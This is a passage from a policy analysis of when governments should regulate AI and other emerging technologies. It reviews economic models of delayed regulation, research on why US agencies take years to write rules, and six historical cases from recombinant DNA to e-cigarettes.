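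Adoption is reversible only if the technology can be switched off and a government can order the shutdown. If the government manages this with probability w, the trial is worth 8 − 28(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above about 0.71. Gans's case for faster adoption therefore depends on a regulator that can respond promptly, and it is weakest where regulators lack capacity or legislatures are deadlocked.

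*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time, since some side effects take time to appear. It also assumes that scaling up a technology is irreversible and that companies may know more than the regulator. It proves that an adjustable speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up in each period, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Both proposals require the regulator to have power over companies from the start.

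### Do the assumptions fit AI?

Some uses of AI cause harm that is easier to undo than others. An employer can switch off software that ranks job applicants, and a court can award damages to applicants the software wrongly rejected. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. A single policy of waiting to regulate every use of AI would therefore treat very different risks alike.

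Using an AI system reveals some harms that lab tests miss. Gans points out that lab tests can identify a system's direct effects but may not predict how people will respond to it. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, or it might give them new ways to learn. But a policy of demanding evidence before regulating can work only if someone can get that evidence. A rejected applicant, for instance, sees only one decision, and discrimination shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

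Rare disasters are harder still to learn about by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, an 8% chance of disaster remains after 20 years without one. Rinehart argues that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. Developers can also learn through safety research, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when they should set aside extra time for it. Delaying that research is worthwhile only if stronger models will make it more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the hazards in the meantime may outweigh the gain.

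There is less evidence on whether companies become harder to regulate as they grow. Collingridge expected an established technology to resist control, and Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator may lose the incentive to follow through as a technology scales up. Gans leaves the concentration of power out of his model and doubts that learning would do much to address it. But large companies sometimes ask for rules. Rinehart explains Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps partly as an attempt to reduce its legal risk, since one federal law is easier to comply with than many state laws. So as companies grow, rules that suit the largest ones may become easier to pass, while rules that would cost them sales may become harder to pass. A legislature that waits may not have the same choice of rules later.

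An early rule can be harder to undo than a late one, and Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) give an example in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications based on "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. The rule was hard to correct because it held back the alternatives that could have shown it to be a mistake. Regulation was not the only cause, however. Gans cites research that attributes the choice of reactors to military priorities.

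Bryan and Teodoridis also note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention large language models. But legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024, and in 2026 they postponed its high-risk rules. Legislators can evidently revise an early text, although it is cheaper to postpone duties before they apply than to repeal them after companies have paid to comply. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* recommends that, before adopting a rule, US agencies consider how easily they could revoke it.

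By that standard, a duty to report incidents is very different from a rule that fixes a design, because a regulator can easily drop the duty and can learn from the reports in the meantime. Suppose, in the worked example, that q is only 0.4. Waiting is then worth 8, and the regulator should act now. If a reporting duty raises q to 0.7 but takes 2 off the value of waiting, waiting is worth 20 × 0.7 − 2 = 12, and the regulator does better to hold off on the main rule. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws a similar distinction for companies, which learn from a small trial of AI but not from putting off the decision. *Radical Optionality* applies it to governments, proposing that they avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up their ability to regulate.

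## Why do agencies take so long to write rules?

If a regulator waits two years for evidence and then takes seven to write the rule, people go without protection for nine years. Most research on how long rules take comes from the United States, where federal agencies publish dated proposals and final rules in an official journal, the Federal Register. Researchers disagree about whether US rulemaking is slow in general and about how much of the delay agencies choose.

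### The ossification thesis

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had become rigid and burdensome over the previous fifteen years. He called this "ossification", a word he had heard from the lawyer Donald Elliott. *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, by Yackee and Yackee, traces the argument through the courts, the White House and Congress.

Courts get most of the blame for the delay. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a court set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington began to read those words strictly. Under its "hard look" doctrine, an agency had to explain its decision in detail, justify any break with past practice and consider alternatives. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore gathers a lot of evidence and writes a long justification, which McGarity thought might be the most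 time-consuming part of the process. Richard Pierce, another law professor, estimated that a rule had about a 50% chance of surviving in court. He reasoned that an agency facing those odds after five to ten years of work would write few rules.

The White House reviews rules through its Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies to submit proposed rules to OMB, with an analysis of costs and benefits for the major ones. McGarity noted that a single analysis could cost more than $2 million. Congress had also added requirements. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, for example, requires agencies to prepare a special analysis of any rule that would significantly affect many small businesses or other small entities.

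According to the ossification theory, agencies want to act, but procedure limits their ability to do so. If the theory is right, agencies should propose fewer rules than they used to, take longer to finish them, abandon more, and issue more guidance instead. The FEC's interpretive rule on deepfakes looks like an example of such guidance, although the commissioners gave other reasons for it.

### Two tests on thousands of rules

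In 2010, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin published a statistical test covering 14,495 rules from across the federal government, up to 2006. The law professor Cary Coglianese reports in his review of the study, *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), that agencies finished most of the rules well within two years of proposing them.

The Yackees also compared rules that had to pass through extra procedures with rules that did not, allowing for differences in budgets, deadlines and other factors. Agencies finished rules sooner when OMB reviewed them. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken far longer than usual. The Yackees suspect that agencies give more attention to rules they know the White House will read, and that review adds delay once a rule is stuck for some other reason. If so,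 the time savings may come from the agency's extra effort rather than the review itself.

The Yackees' data began in the 1980s, after rulemaking had supposedly ossified, so it could not show what rulemaking was like before then. For their 2012 study, they therefore went through the Federal Register from 1950 to 1990 and matched proposals with final rules at the Interior Department, which manages public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. They chose Interior partly because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA dates only from 1970. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, and compared those proposed up to 1975 with later ones.

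Two of the predictions failed. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975 than before, and it completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. But rules did take longer. The share finished within 200 days of being proposed fell from about 80% before 1976 to about 40% afterwards, and the share finished within a year fell from 90% to 65%. After the change, the department needed roughly two years to finish 90% of its rules.

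Whether that counts as ossification depends on what one considers a reasonable time. McGarity had described one to two years as typical of the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s and complained of rules that took five. Only 17 of Interior's rules took five years or more. The department also explained its rules at greater length. The average final rule from the National Park Service, with its explanation, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could respond to the public's comments by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House.

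The time an agency takes varies with the type of rule, which the averages don't show. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service, part of the Interior Department, completed nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species. Endangered species rules often depend on complex science, and some are politically charged. A rule on AI would probably have more in common with them than with an ordinary rule, such as a change to the hunting season.

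Funding may also affect how many rules agencies write. From the mid-1970s, spending fell at the Park Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which wrote fewer rules, and rose at the other two main agencies, which wrote more. This is weak evidence because it covers only four agencies, and because Congress had also given the Fish and Wildlife Service a large new job in the Endangered Species Act.

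Other researchers have found the courts less of an obstacle than McGarity supposed. William Jordan followed up 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to an agency. In all but five, the agency still got at least part of what it wanted, often by explaining the rule again. Connor Raso examined whether five agencies, including the FCC, had turned to guidance instead of binding rules between 1996 and 2006, as predicted. He found on average only 0.08 significant guidance documents for every binding rule, though he relied on lists from the agencies' own websites.

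Many US states have the same procedures, and states have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. They found that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly, and concluded that fears that procedures slow rulemaking may be exaggerated. This evidence is less direct than the dates in the Federal Register because it relies on leaders' reports about their own agencies.

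### Did the tests look at the wrong rules?

Pierce (2012) admired the Interior study's data but rejected its conclusion in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply published in the same law review issue.

Pierce objected first that the Yackees started timing rules too late. Courts throw out a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or did not disclose the studies behind it, so an agency has to do most of the work before it proposes anything. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to Interior and estimated that most of its rules took six to eight years in all. The estimate is shaky, because the EPA's pollution standards need far more preparation than most Interior rules. But the Yackees acknowledge that they left out the work before the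 proposal, and nobody knows how long it took.

Pierce also thought they had counted the wrong rules. He agreed that most of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year are uncontroversial and quick, and he admitted that he and others had described the thesis too broadly. They meant the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year, roughly those the White House classes as economically significant. Every study of such rules had found that they took many years, but most covered only one or a few rules. Pierce's narrower thesis is therefore easier to believe than the original, but researchers had hardly tested it.

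He also thinks 1975 was the wrong dividing line, because courts had already made rulemaking onerous by then, in some cases by demanding oral hearings, and the Supreme Court partly lifted that burden in 1973 and 1978. If he is right, the Yackees were comparing two ossified periods, which would explain why they found so little change in the number of rules abandoned. But Interior's rules became slower just as the Supreme Court was removing obstacles, and his argument would explain that only if the hard look doctrine that remained slowed rulemaking more than the hearings had.

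Pierce proposed looking to Congress to define what counts as too slow, since it often sets deadlines for rules. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in environmental legislation. But missed deadlines don't show why the agency was late, and Congress may have asked for more than any agency could deliver in the time allowed.

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Mills, 2019) later examined the high-stakes rules that Pierce cared about, tracking the jobs of the officials responsible for economically significant rules proposed over four years. Agencies finished sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff. So even for major rules, which all face the same courts and White House review, speed depends partly on how an agency organises its own work.

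### Seven years for a workplace standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for most American workplaces, is a clear case of slow rulemaking. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took between 15 months and 19 years to issue, with an average of seven years and nine months. GAO counted from when OSHA first announced work on a standard, so these figures include the time before the proposal.

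| Rules | Before the proposal | From proposal to final rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior, 1950–1975 | Not measured | 90% within about a year | Yackee and Yackee |
| Interior, 1976–1990 | Not measured | 65% within a year, 90% within about two | Yackee and Yackee |
| EPA, 90 rules on toxic air pollutants | 4 years on average | 1.5 years on average | Pierce, citing Wagner and colleagues |
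| OSHA, 58 standards, 1981–2010 | 4.5 years on average | 3.25 years on average | GAO |

These figures understate how long OSHA takes, because they include only standards that it finished. By 2012 it had still not finished a silica standard it began in 1997 or a beryllium standard it began in 2000. Its output also fell, from 24 of the standards in the 1980s to 23 in the 1990s and only ten in the following decade.

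Officials and outside experts told the GAO that the delays came from the growing number of required procedures and the strict standard of review that courts apply to OSHA's rules, as McGarity would have predicted. They also said that OSHA's priorities kept shifting, and that when it concentrated on one standard, it paid less attention to others that had been priorities. Shifting priorities in this way is a kind of choice, though a better-staffed agency might not have had to make it. OSHA can act faster by using an emergency temporary standard, but it had not done so since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too hard to compile.

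OSHA also has trouble finding out what happens in the places it regulates. Its sister agency for mines inspects every mine at least twice a year and can draw on a research group that studies only mines. OSHA is responsible for more than eight million worksites in almost every industry, and it depends on time-consuming visits to learn about their hazards. A regulator responsible for AI wherever companies use it would have much the same problem.

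### Waiting for friendlier politics

McGarity and Pierce describe delay as something others impose on an agency. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that agencies also delay on purpose. Her article *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) analyses more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. It uses event-history analysis to estimate how likely an agency is to finish a pending rule at any given moment and how that likelihood changes with circumstances.

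Potter found that agencies slow down significantly when the president, Congress or the courts are more likely to object to a rule, which she calls "slow-rolling". When the political climate is favourable, agencies rush to finalise rules. The complexity of the rules does not explain this pattern.

An agency may delay a proposed rule because the president dislikes it. If that president has a year left in office, the White House may send back a rule finished now, while the next president may welcome it. The agency can keep studying the comments until after the election, and from outside the delay looks like thoroughness or a shortage of staff.

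This is strategic deferral for political reasons. The agency delays a rule to save it, waiting to learn who wins the election, and isn't necessarily trying to spare an industry. It may already know enough about the technology, in which case the delay doesn't improve the rule.

Potter extended the argument in a book, *Bending the Rules*, which uses rules proposed between 1995 and 2014 to study how agencies write proposals as well as how fast they finish them. In a sample of about 2,900 proposed rules, she found that agencies wrote longer preambles, the explanations that accompany a rule, when courts were deciding many cases in their field. They also did so when the president or Congress was likely to be hostile and interest groups opposed the agency. In her view, a long preamble can show that an agency prepared the rule carefully, but it can also discourage busy officials from reading closely.

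In *Bending the Rules*, a review named after the book, the law professor Bernard Bell doubts that last step. He points out that an agency acting sincerely would also write more if it expected a demanding judge, because the judge will want its reasons. An agency that wanted to hide a rule could more easily write an obscure summary. Potter found that summaries became harder to read only when courts were active, and then only modestly. Bell criticises her findings on drafting and finds her analyses of the other tactics convincing, but he also quotes her warning that it is "not always easy to tell" slow-rolling from an honest wish for more information or wider agreement.

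In *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, Potter argues that an agency trying only to write the best possible rule would have no reason to write differently when the politics change, and her data show that agencies do write differently. She counts lengthening a preamble to satisfy a court as strategy. She means nothing sinister by the word, and compares it to handing the boss a project for approval late on a Friday afternoon. She accepts that no single test settles the matter.

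This disagreement is partly about what to call the same behaviour. An agency that spends an extra year preparing for a hostile court is acting strategically in Potter's sense, but the delay is also what McGarity meant by ossification. A slowdown caused by active courts is therefore consistent with both incapacity and deferral. The slowdown under an unfriendly president or Congress is better evidence of a choice, though a president can also hold up a rule directly through OMB, and Congress can cut an agency's budget.

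Potter's measures of hostility are also rough. She counts a president as opposed to an agency if the president's party usually is, whatever the president thinks of the particular rule. Another law professor, Jennifer Nou, objected that this captures hypothetical opposition and perhaps not actual opposition. Potter agreed that surveys of the officials involved would be better, but nobody has them for thousands of rules. Agencies probably choose some of their delays, but her results cannot show whether deliberate waiting explains a tenth of the total delay or half.

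### What happens when Congress orders a rule?

An agency has less room to wait when a statute requires a rule than when it only allows one. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee measured the difference at the Interior Department. For almost 350 laws from four decades that gave the department new power to make rules, they counted the time from each law to the first draft rule that relied on it. In The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, they report a median of just over a year when Congress expressly ordered a rule, and many years when it left the decision to the department.

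The same department, with the same procedures and courts, was evidently able to draft rules much faster when it had to, so much of the delay under the permissive laws must reflect what it chose to work on. It was not necessarily avoiding the subject, since an agency with too few staff to use all its powers will naturally start with the rules Congress has demanded. Congress may also have given orders mainly where it already knew what it wanted, which would make those rules easier to draft. After drafting a rule, the department might need another year or two to make it final, at the pace the Yackees found for the period after 1975.

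Deadlines also help. Haeder and Yackee found that agencies were more likely to respond promptly when the statute set a deadline or Congress held hearings before passing it. The Yackees' earlier government-wide study also linked deadlines with faster completion. At OSHA, Congress or a court set the timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took four years and seven months on average, about half as long as the others. But Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

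These results are compatible with the EPA's poor record of meeting deadlines. If a rule would otherwise take eight years and Congress demands it in two, an agency that finishes in five has missed the deadline by three years but still finished three years sooner than it would have without one. A deadline may also delay other rules if the agency takes staff off them to meet it, but none of these studies measures that effect.

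### Would a rule on AI be fast or slow?

The research suggests that the time needed to write an AI rule would depend heavily on the rule. An agency with clear legal power and an uncontroversial proposal could expect to finish in a year or two. A rule imposing costly safety duties on AI developers would belong with Pierce's high-stakes rules. If an agency had started on one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and moved at OSHA's average pace, it would finish in August 2030.

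Rapid technical change could make the process even slower. A court can strike down a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it. If an agency proposed a rule for chatbots and companies then switched to agents, which act on a user's behalf, the agency might have to either finish a rule that no longer fit or propose a new one. Interior rarely faced this problem with grazing permits, so its record may understate how long an AI rule would take.

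The studies also offer little evidence about rules that agencies never propose. Potter's data and the Interior comparison start with proposals, and the GAO counted finished standards, so the FEC's refusal to propose a rule on deepfakes would appear in none of them. The Yackees acknowledge that Interior might have avoided controversial subjects because it expected trouble, which their figures would not show. Haeder and Yackee avoid part of this problem by starting from statutes, but they can study only cases where a statute gives an agency the power to act.

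Politics has also changed since most of these rules were written. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a new rule by joint resolution. Congress used it once through 2014, against OSHA's ergonomics standard, and then 16 times between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and Potter's reply to her critics. If Congress is now more likely to overturn a finished rule, agencies have more reason to wait for a friendly Congress and to hurry once they have one.

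None of this research measures how uncertain a technology was, so it can't test whether agencies wait for a technology to settle. Potter's method could be adapted to do so. If an agency's work on AI stalled before elections and resumed after them, regardless of new findings, the agency was probably waiting for more favorable political conditions. If the work resumed when new evidence arrived, regardless of who was in power, the agency was more likely waiting to learn.

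## How long did earlier technologies wait for rules, and why?

The history of a single technology can show how well people understood it when its rule was late. The table below gives the dates of the same four events for six American cases. A rule counts as binding if people can lose something, such as a research grant, by ignoring it, and its date is when it began to apply.

| Technology | First alarm or wide use | Legal authority | First binding rule | Main revision |
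|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973: biologists warn of hazards | Existing power of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over research it funds | June 1976: NIH guidelines | January 1979: looser guidelines |
| Commercial internet | April 1995: last federal limits on commercial traffic end | October 1998, for children's privacy only | April 2000: children's privacy rule | July 2013: broader version of that rule |
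| Medical software | 1985–87: Therac-25 radiation overdoses | May 1976: Medical Device Amendments | June 1997: design rules for device makers | December 2016: statute exempts some software |
| Small drones | February 2007: aviation regulator's notice on unmanned aircraft | 1958 for all aircraft; February 2012 order to admit drones | December 2015: registration; August 2016: general rule | April 2021: remote identification |
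| E-cigarettes | About 2007: US sales begin | June 2009: power to extend tobacco law | August 2016: extension to e-cigarettes | July 2019: court sets a new deadline |
| Home digital recording | 1987: digital tape recorders go on sale in Japan | Congress legislated directly | October 1992: Audio Home Recording Act | None |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research splices genes from one organism into another. In 1973 some biologists doing this research worried that they might turn a harmless bacterium into an infectious one. Colleagues called for a pause on certain experiments in 1974, and the Asilomar meeting recommended safeguards in February 1975. Guidelines took effect sixteen months later for NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded (NIH, 1976).

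The NIH could move quickly because it needed no new law. Fredrickson, its director at the time, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he could already set conditions for grantees without a hearing or public comment. He held a hearing anyway, but he issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, which could have taken years, and accepted the risk of a lawsuit.

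Correcting the guidelines took longer than writing them. Within six months, by Fredrickson's account, they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for revising them, and looser ones did not take effect until January 1979. By July 1981, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the agency had exempted research with that strain, which about 80% of studies used.

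The guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, although Johnson reports that most companies followed them voluntarily. Binding everyone would have required a statute. Two major bills cleared committees, one in each chamber, but neither reached the floor. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to a divided Congress, in which some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. Deadlock was probably not the only reason. Fredrickson recalls that legislators lost their enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978, after scientists had lobbied them.

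### The commercial internet

US policy on electronic commerce offers unusually direct evidence of strategic deferral. On 1 July 1997 the White House published a framework under which the private sector would lead and governments would avoid "undue restrictions". President Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997) reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act.

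The administration did say it would reconsider its approach to privacy if industry self-regulation failed. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, reported that 89% of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information from children. Congress passed a children's privacy law that October, and the FTC's rule took effect in April 2000.

The FTC concluded in May 2000 that self-regulation had fallen short for adults too and asked Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress had still not passed one 25 years later. The deliberate wait had become a deadlock, even though the evidence the administration said it was waiting for had arrived within three years.

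### Medical software

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that replaced the hardware safeguards of earlier models with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave some patients up to 100 times the prescribed dose. The FDA, which had gained authority over medical devices in 1976, had cleared the machine as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

In *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014), Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, traces the FDA's response over the next quarter-century. The agency published a draft software policy in 1987 and updated it in 1989. The draft promised the "least degree of regulatory control" that would reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. It would have exempted software that advised a doctor or nurse if they had time to check the advice. The FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it.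 The agency later explained that devices containing software had become too numerous and varied for one policy to cover them all.

The delay began as strategic deferral, since the agency had the power to make rules, had a draft, and had said it preferred restraint. By 2005 the delay looked more like an inability to regulate, which waiting had helped to cause, much as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

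In the meantime, the FDA created dozens of regulatory categories for devices containing software, and in 1996 it issued a rule, applicable from June 1997, that required manufacturers to control how they designed devices. These steps complicate the link that Cortez draws between weak oversight and later injuries. He cites a *New York Times* investigation that found 621 radiotherapy mistakes in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In one case, software crashed and lost the settings that shaped the beam, and a hospital gave a cancer patient fatal doses on three consecutive days. But the design rule already applied by then, and in 50 of the 621 mistakes, patients received radiation meant for someone else. A stricter software rule might have prevented some of the 621, but we can't tell how many from the total alone.

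The FDA's restraint also became harder to reverse in 2016, when Congress removed some health software from the agency's authority. Parts of the statute wrote the agency's existing leniency into law, as *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) notes. In 2017 the FDA issued draft guidance on software that advises clinicians, which it replaced with another draft in 2019, according to *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*. It finished the guidance in 2022. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes a more ambitious experiment that would shift scrutiny from products to their makers and from before sale to after. After a pilot, the agency concluded in 2022 that it would need new powers from Congress to do this.

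### Small drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has regulated aircraft since 1958. In February 2007 it announced that nobody could fly a drone commercially without its specific approval. In February 2012 Congress ordered it to admit civil drones to the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA proposed a rule for small drones in February 2015, and it took effect on 29 August 2016, eleven months after the deadline.

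The FAA was still working to meet the deadline when it passed, which suggests the agency lacked the capacity to meet it. The FAA was used to certifying each type of aircraft and licensing each pilot, which made little sense for a two-kilogram drone. In June 2014, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the agency would be late, citing missing technical standards and poor management.

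Companies had a strong reason to want the drone rule because commercial flights were illegal without approval. E-cigarette makers had a reason to prefer delay, since their products stayed on sale until a rule was issued. Congress had also let the FAA approve some drone flights before the rule was ready, and by mid-2016 the agency had granted more than 5,000 exemptions with binding conditions.

In the same 2012 statute, Congress barred the FAA from making rules for most model aircraft flown by hobbyists. The agency nevertheless required owners to register their drones from December 2015, only two months after announcing the plan. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017 because it violated the ban. Congress restored registration that December and repealed the ban in 2018.

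### E-cigarettes

The FDA first treated e-cigarettes as unapproved drug products and stopped shipments at the border. An importer sued, and in December 2010 an appeals court held that the agency had to regulate them as tobacco products unless sellers made therapeutic claims. A June 2009 statute had given the FDA immediate power over cigarettes, but the agency had to write a rule to extend that power to other tobacco products. It announced this plan in April 2011 and proposed the rule in April 2014, and the rule took effect in August 2016.

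The lawsuit and the need for a rule explain part of this delay, but not why a proposal took three years. That could reflect either a lack of capacity or a decision to wait. Meanwhile, e-cigarette use among high-school students rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015, according to the national survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The FDA's next step was a clear case of strategic deferral. Makers of products already on sale had until August 2018 to apply for the agency's approval. In August 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline to August 2022, saying it needed time to explain what applications should contain and wanted to encourage less harmful alternatives to cigarettes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued. In May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland found the postponement unlawful, and in July he gave companies ten months to apply. The pandemic then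 delayed the deadline until September 2020.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that delays like this happen because agencies must gather a great deal of information before they can justify a rule, and that the industry meanwhile becomes powerful enough to resist it. That may describe the years before 2016, but by 2017 the FDA had already justified its rule, so the need for information cannot fully explain the postponement.

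Student use climbed again, from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, but the moved deadline does not account for the whole increase. Under the original timetable, companies that applied on time could have kept selling until August 2019 while the FDA reviewed their products, and most of the increase would have fallen within that period.

### Home digital recording

Digital audio tape let people copy music without the loss of quality of ordinary tape copies. Recorders went on sale in Japan in 1987, but record companies' threats to sue largely kept them out of American shops until 1990. The recording and electronics industries then reached a deal, which Congress enacted in October 1992. Manufacturers had to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and pay royalties of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media. The wait ended when the two industries agreed, so the deadlock between them explains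 it better than ignorance of the technology does.

The statute did not cover general-purpose computers, and copying soon moved to them. In June 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the statute because it copied from a computer's hard drive. *Radical Optionality* contrasts the statute with the government's hands-off approach to the internet, and says the hands-off approach holds up better in hindsight. That is probably true for innovation but less clear for privacy.

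*Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that regulators should hold back while a technology is still taking shape. In 1992, the difficulty was knowing which technology to watch. Congress regulated the tape recorder, a finished product with a clear purpose, and deliberately left out the computer, which later made the law obsolete.

### Warn companies or bind them?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, an agency can do better with informal threats than by making a formal rule or doing nothing. Such a threat might be a speech, a warning letter or a private meeting that warns of possible action. A formal rule could lock in bad guesses for years, while doing nothing would give up any influence during a critical period.

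One of the main examples in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) is a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. In 2005 the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled for $15,000 and admitted nothing. The FCC then put similar principles into a policy statement and enforced it against Comcast, a much larger company, in 2008. The threat worked until Comcast sued, and in 2010 the court ruled that the FCC had no authority to act as it had.

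In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) disputes Wu's case for caution. He argues that threats become entrenched as weak defaults, which an agency may abandon only after a disaster. He prefers that agencies adopt binding measures early and limit the risk of error with timing rules, such as expiry dates. If agencies do use threats, he thinks the threats should be a short prelude to binding law. In his account, the FDA failed because it relied on draft guidance for 18 years, and the FCC did better because it adopted a binding internet rule in December 2010.

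The FCC has since become a weaker example. An appeals court struck down most of the 2010 rule in January 2014. The commission adopted a stronger rule in 2015, and the same court upheld it, but the FCC's leadership then changed. Judge Srinivasan opposed rehearing the case, *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC*, in 2017, partly because the commission was already planning to replace the rule. The commission repealed the rule that December and restored it in 2024, but another appeals court held in January 2025 that it lacked the power to restore it. Without a clear statute from Congress, the FCC's binding rules gave companies no more certainty than Powell's speech had.

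The FDA's record is also an imperfect test of Wu's argument. He excludes policy guidelines from his definition of a threat, and a promise of minimal regulation is not much of a threat. He also says that informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry matures, so he doesn't have to defend a draft policy that lasted until 2005. But Cortez has the stronger argument on one point, because nothing in Wu's scheme makes an agency notice when an industry has matured.

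Brito objects that an agency facing uncertainty can also open an inquiry, or start a rulemaking and abandon it if the evidence proves weak. He also corrects another of Wu's examples, in which FTC warning letters about clothing falsely sold as bamboo led to action against manufacturers. The FTC acted against the manufacturers first, in August 2009, and wrote to 78 retailers the following January. If the letters worked, the earlier cases may have been the reason. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, similarly suggests that a threat carries more weight when officials have already taken concrete steps towards a rule.

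Even a credible threat of regulation can backfire. E-cigarette makers had five years' warning that the FDA meant to regulate them. The 2016 rule let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers applied for approval, so companies had good reason to launch products before it took effect.

The NIH guidelines came closest to an early binding rule of the kind Cortez favours. They protected the public while the danger was uncertain, and the agency loosened them as it learned more. However, it took two years to loosen them after their flaws became clear, and an expiry date would have forced an earlier review. The FAA's exemptions for commercial drones were another form of temporary regulation, and each usually lasted two years. They worked because flying without an exemption was illegal, so companies had to apply and accept the conditions.

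An agency can adopt temporary rules early only if it can write them quickly and has the power to enforce them. The NIH met both conditions. The FAA wrote its drone registration rule quickly but lacked the power to apply it to hobbyists. On this evidence, early binding rules seem better than threats when an agency has clear authority and faces a known hazard, as the FDA did in 1987. An agency whose authority is in doubt may only be able to threaten, and it should expect the first large company to defy the threat.

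### How far can six cases be trusted?

Writers on regulation return to these cases because something about them was dramatic or went wrong. The list leaves out technologies that existing law handled without difficulty, and products that failed commercially before anyone regulated them, for which waiting was plainly the right choice. All six cases are American and they were not chosen at random, so the share that fits each explanation is not evidence of how common that explanation is.

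The length of a lag also depends on the starting date. The next table gives each lag twice, measured from an early date and from a later one that is about as easy to defend.

| Technology | Earlier start | Lag in years | Later start | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 warning | 3.0 | Asilomar, 1975 | 1.3 |
| Internet, children's privacy | Commercial opening, 1995 | 5.0 | FTC survey, 1998 | 1.8 |
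| Home digital recording | Sales in Japan, 1987 | 5.6 | US sales, 1990 | 2.3 |
| E-cigarettes | US sales, about 2007 | about 9 | Court ruling, 2010 | 5.7 |
| Small drones, general rule | FAA notice, 2007 | 9.5 | Statute, 2012 | 4.5 |
| Medical software | First overdose, 1985 | 12.0 | Draft policy, 1987 | 9.7 |

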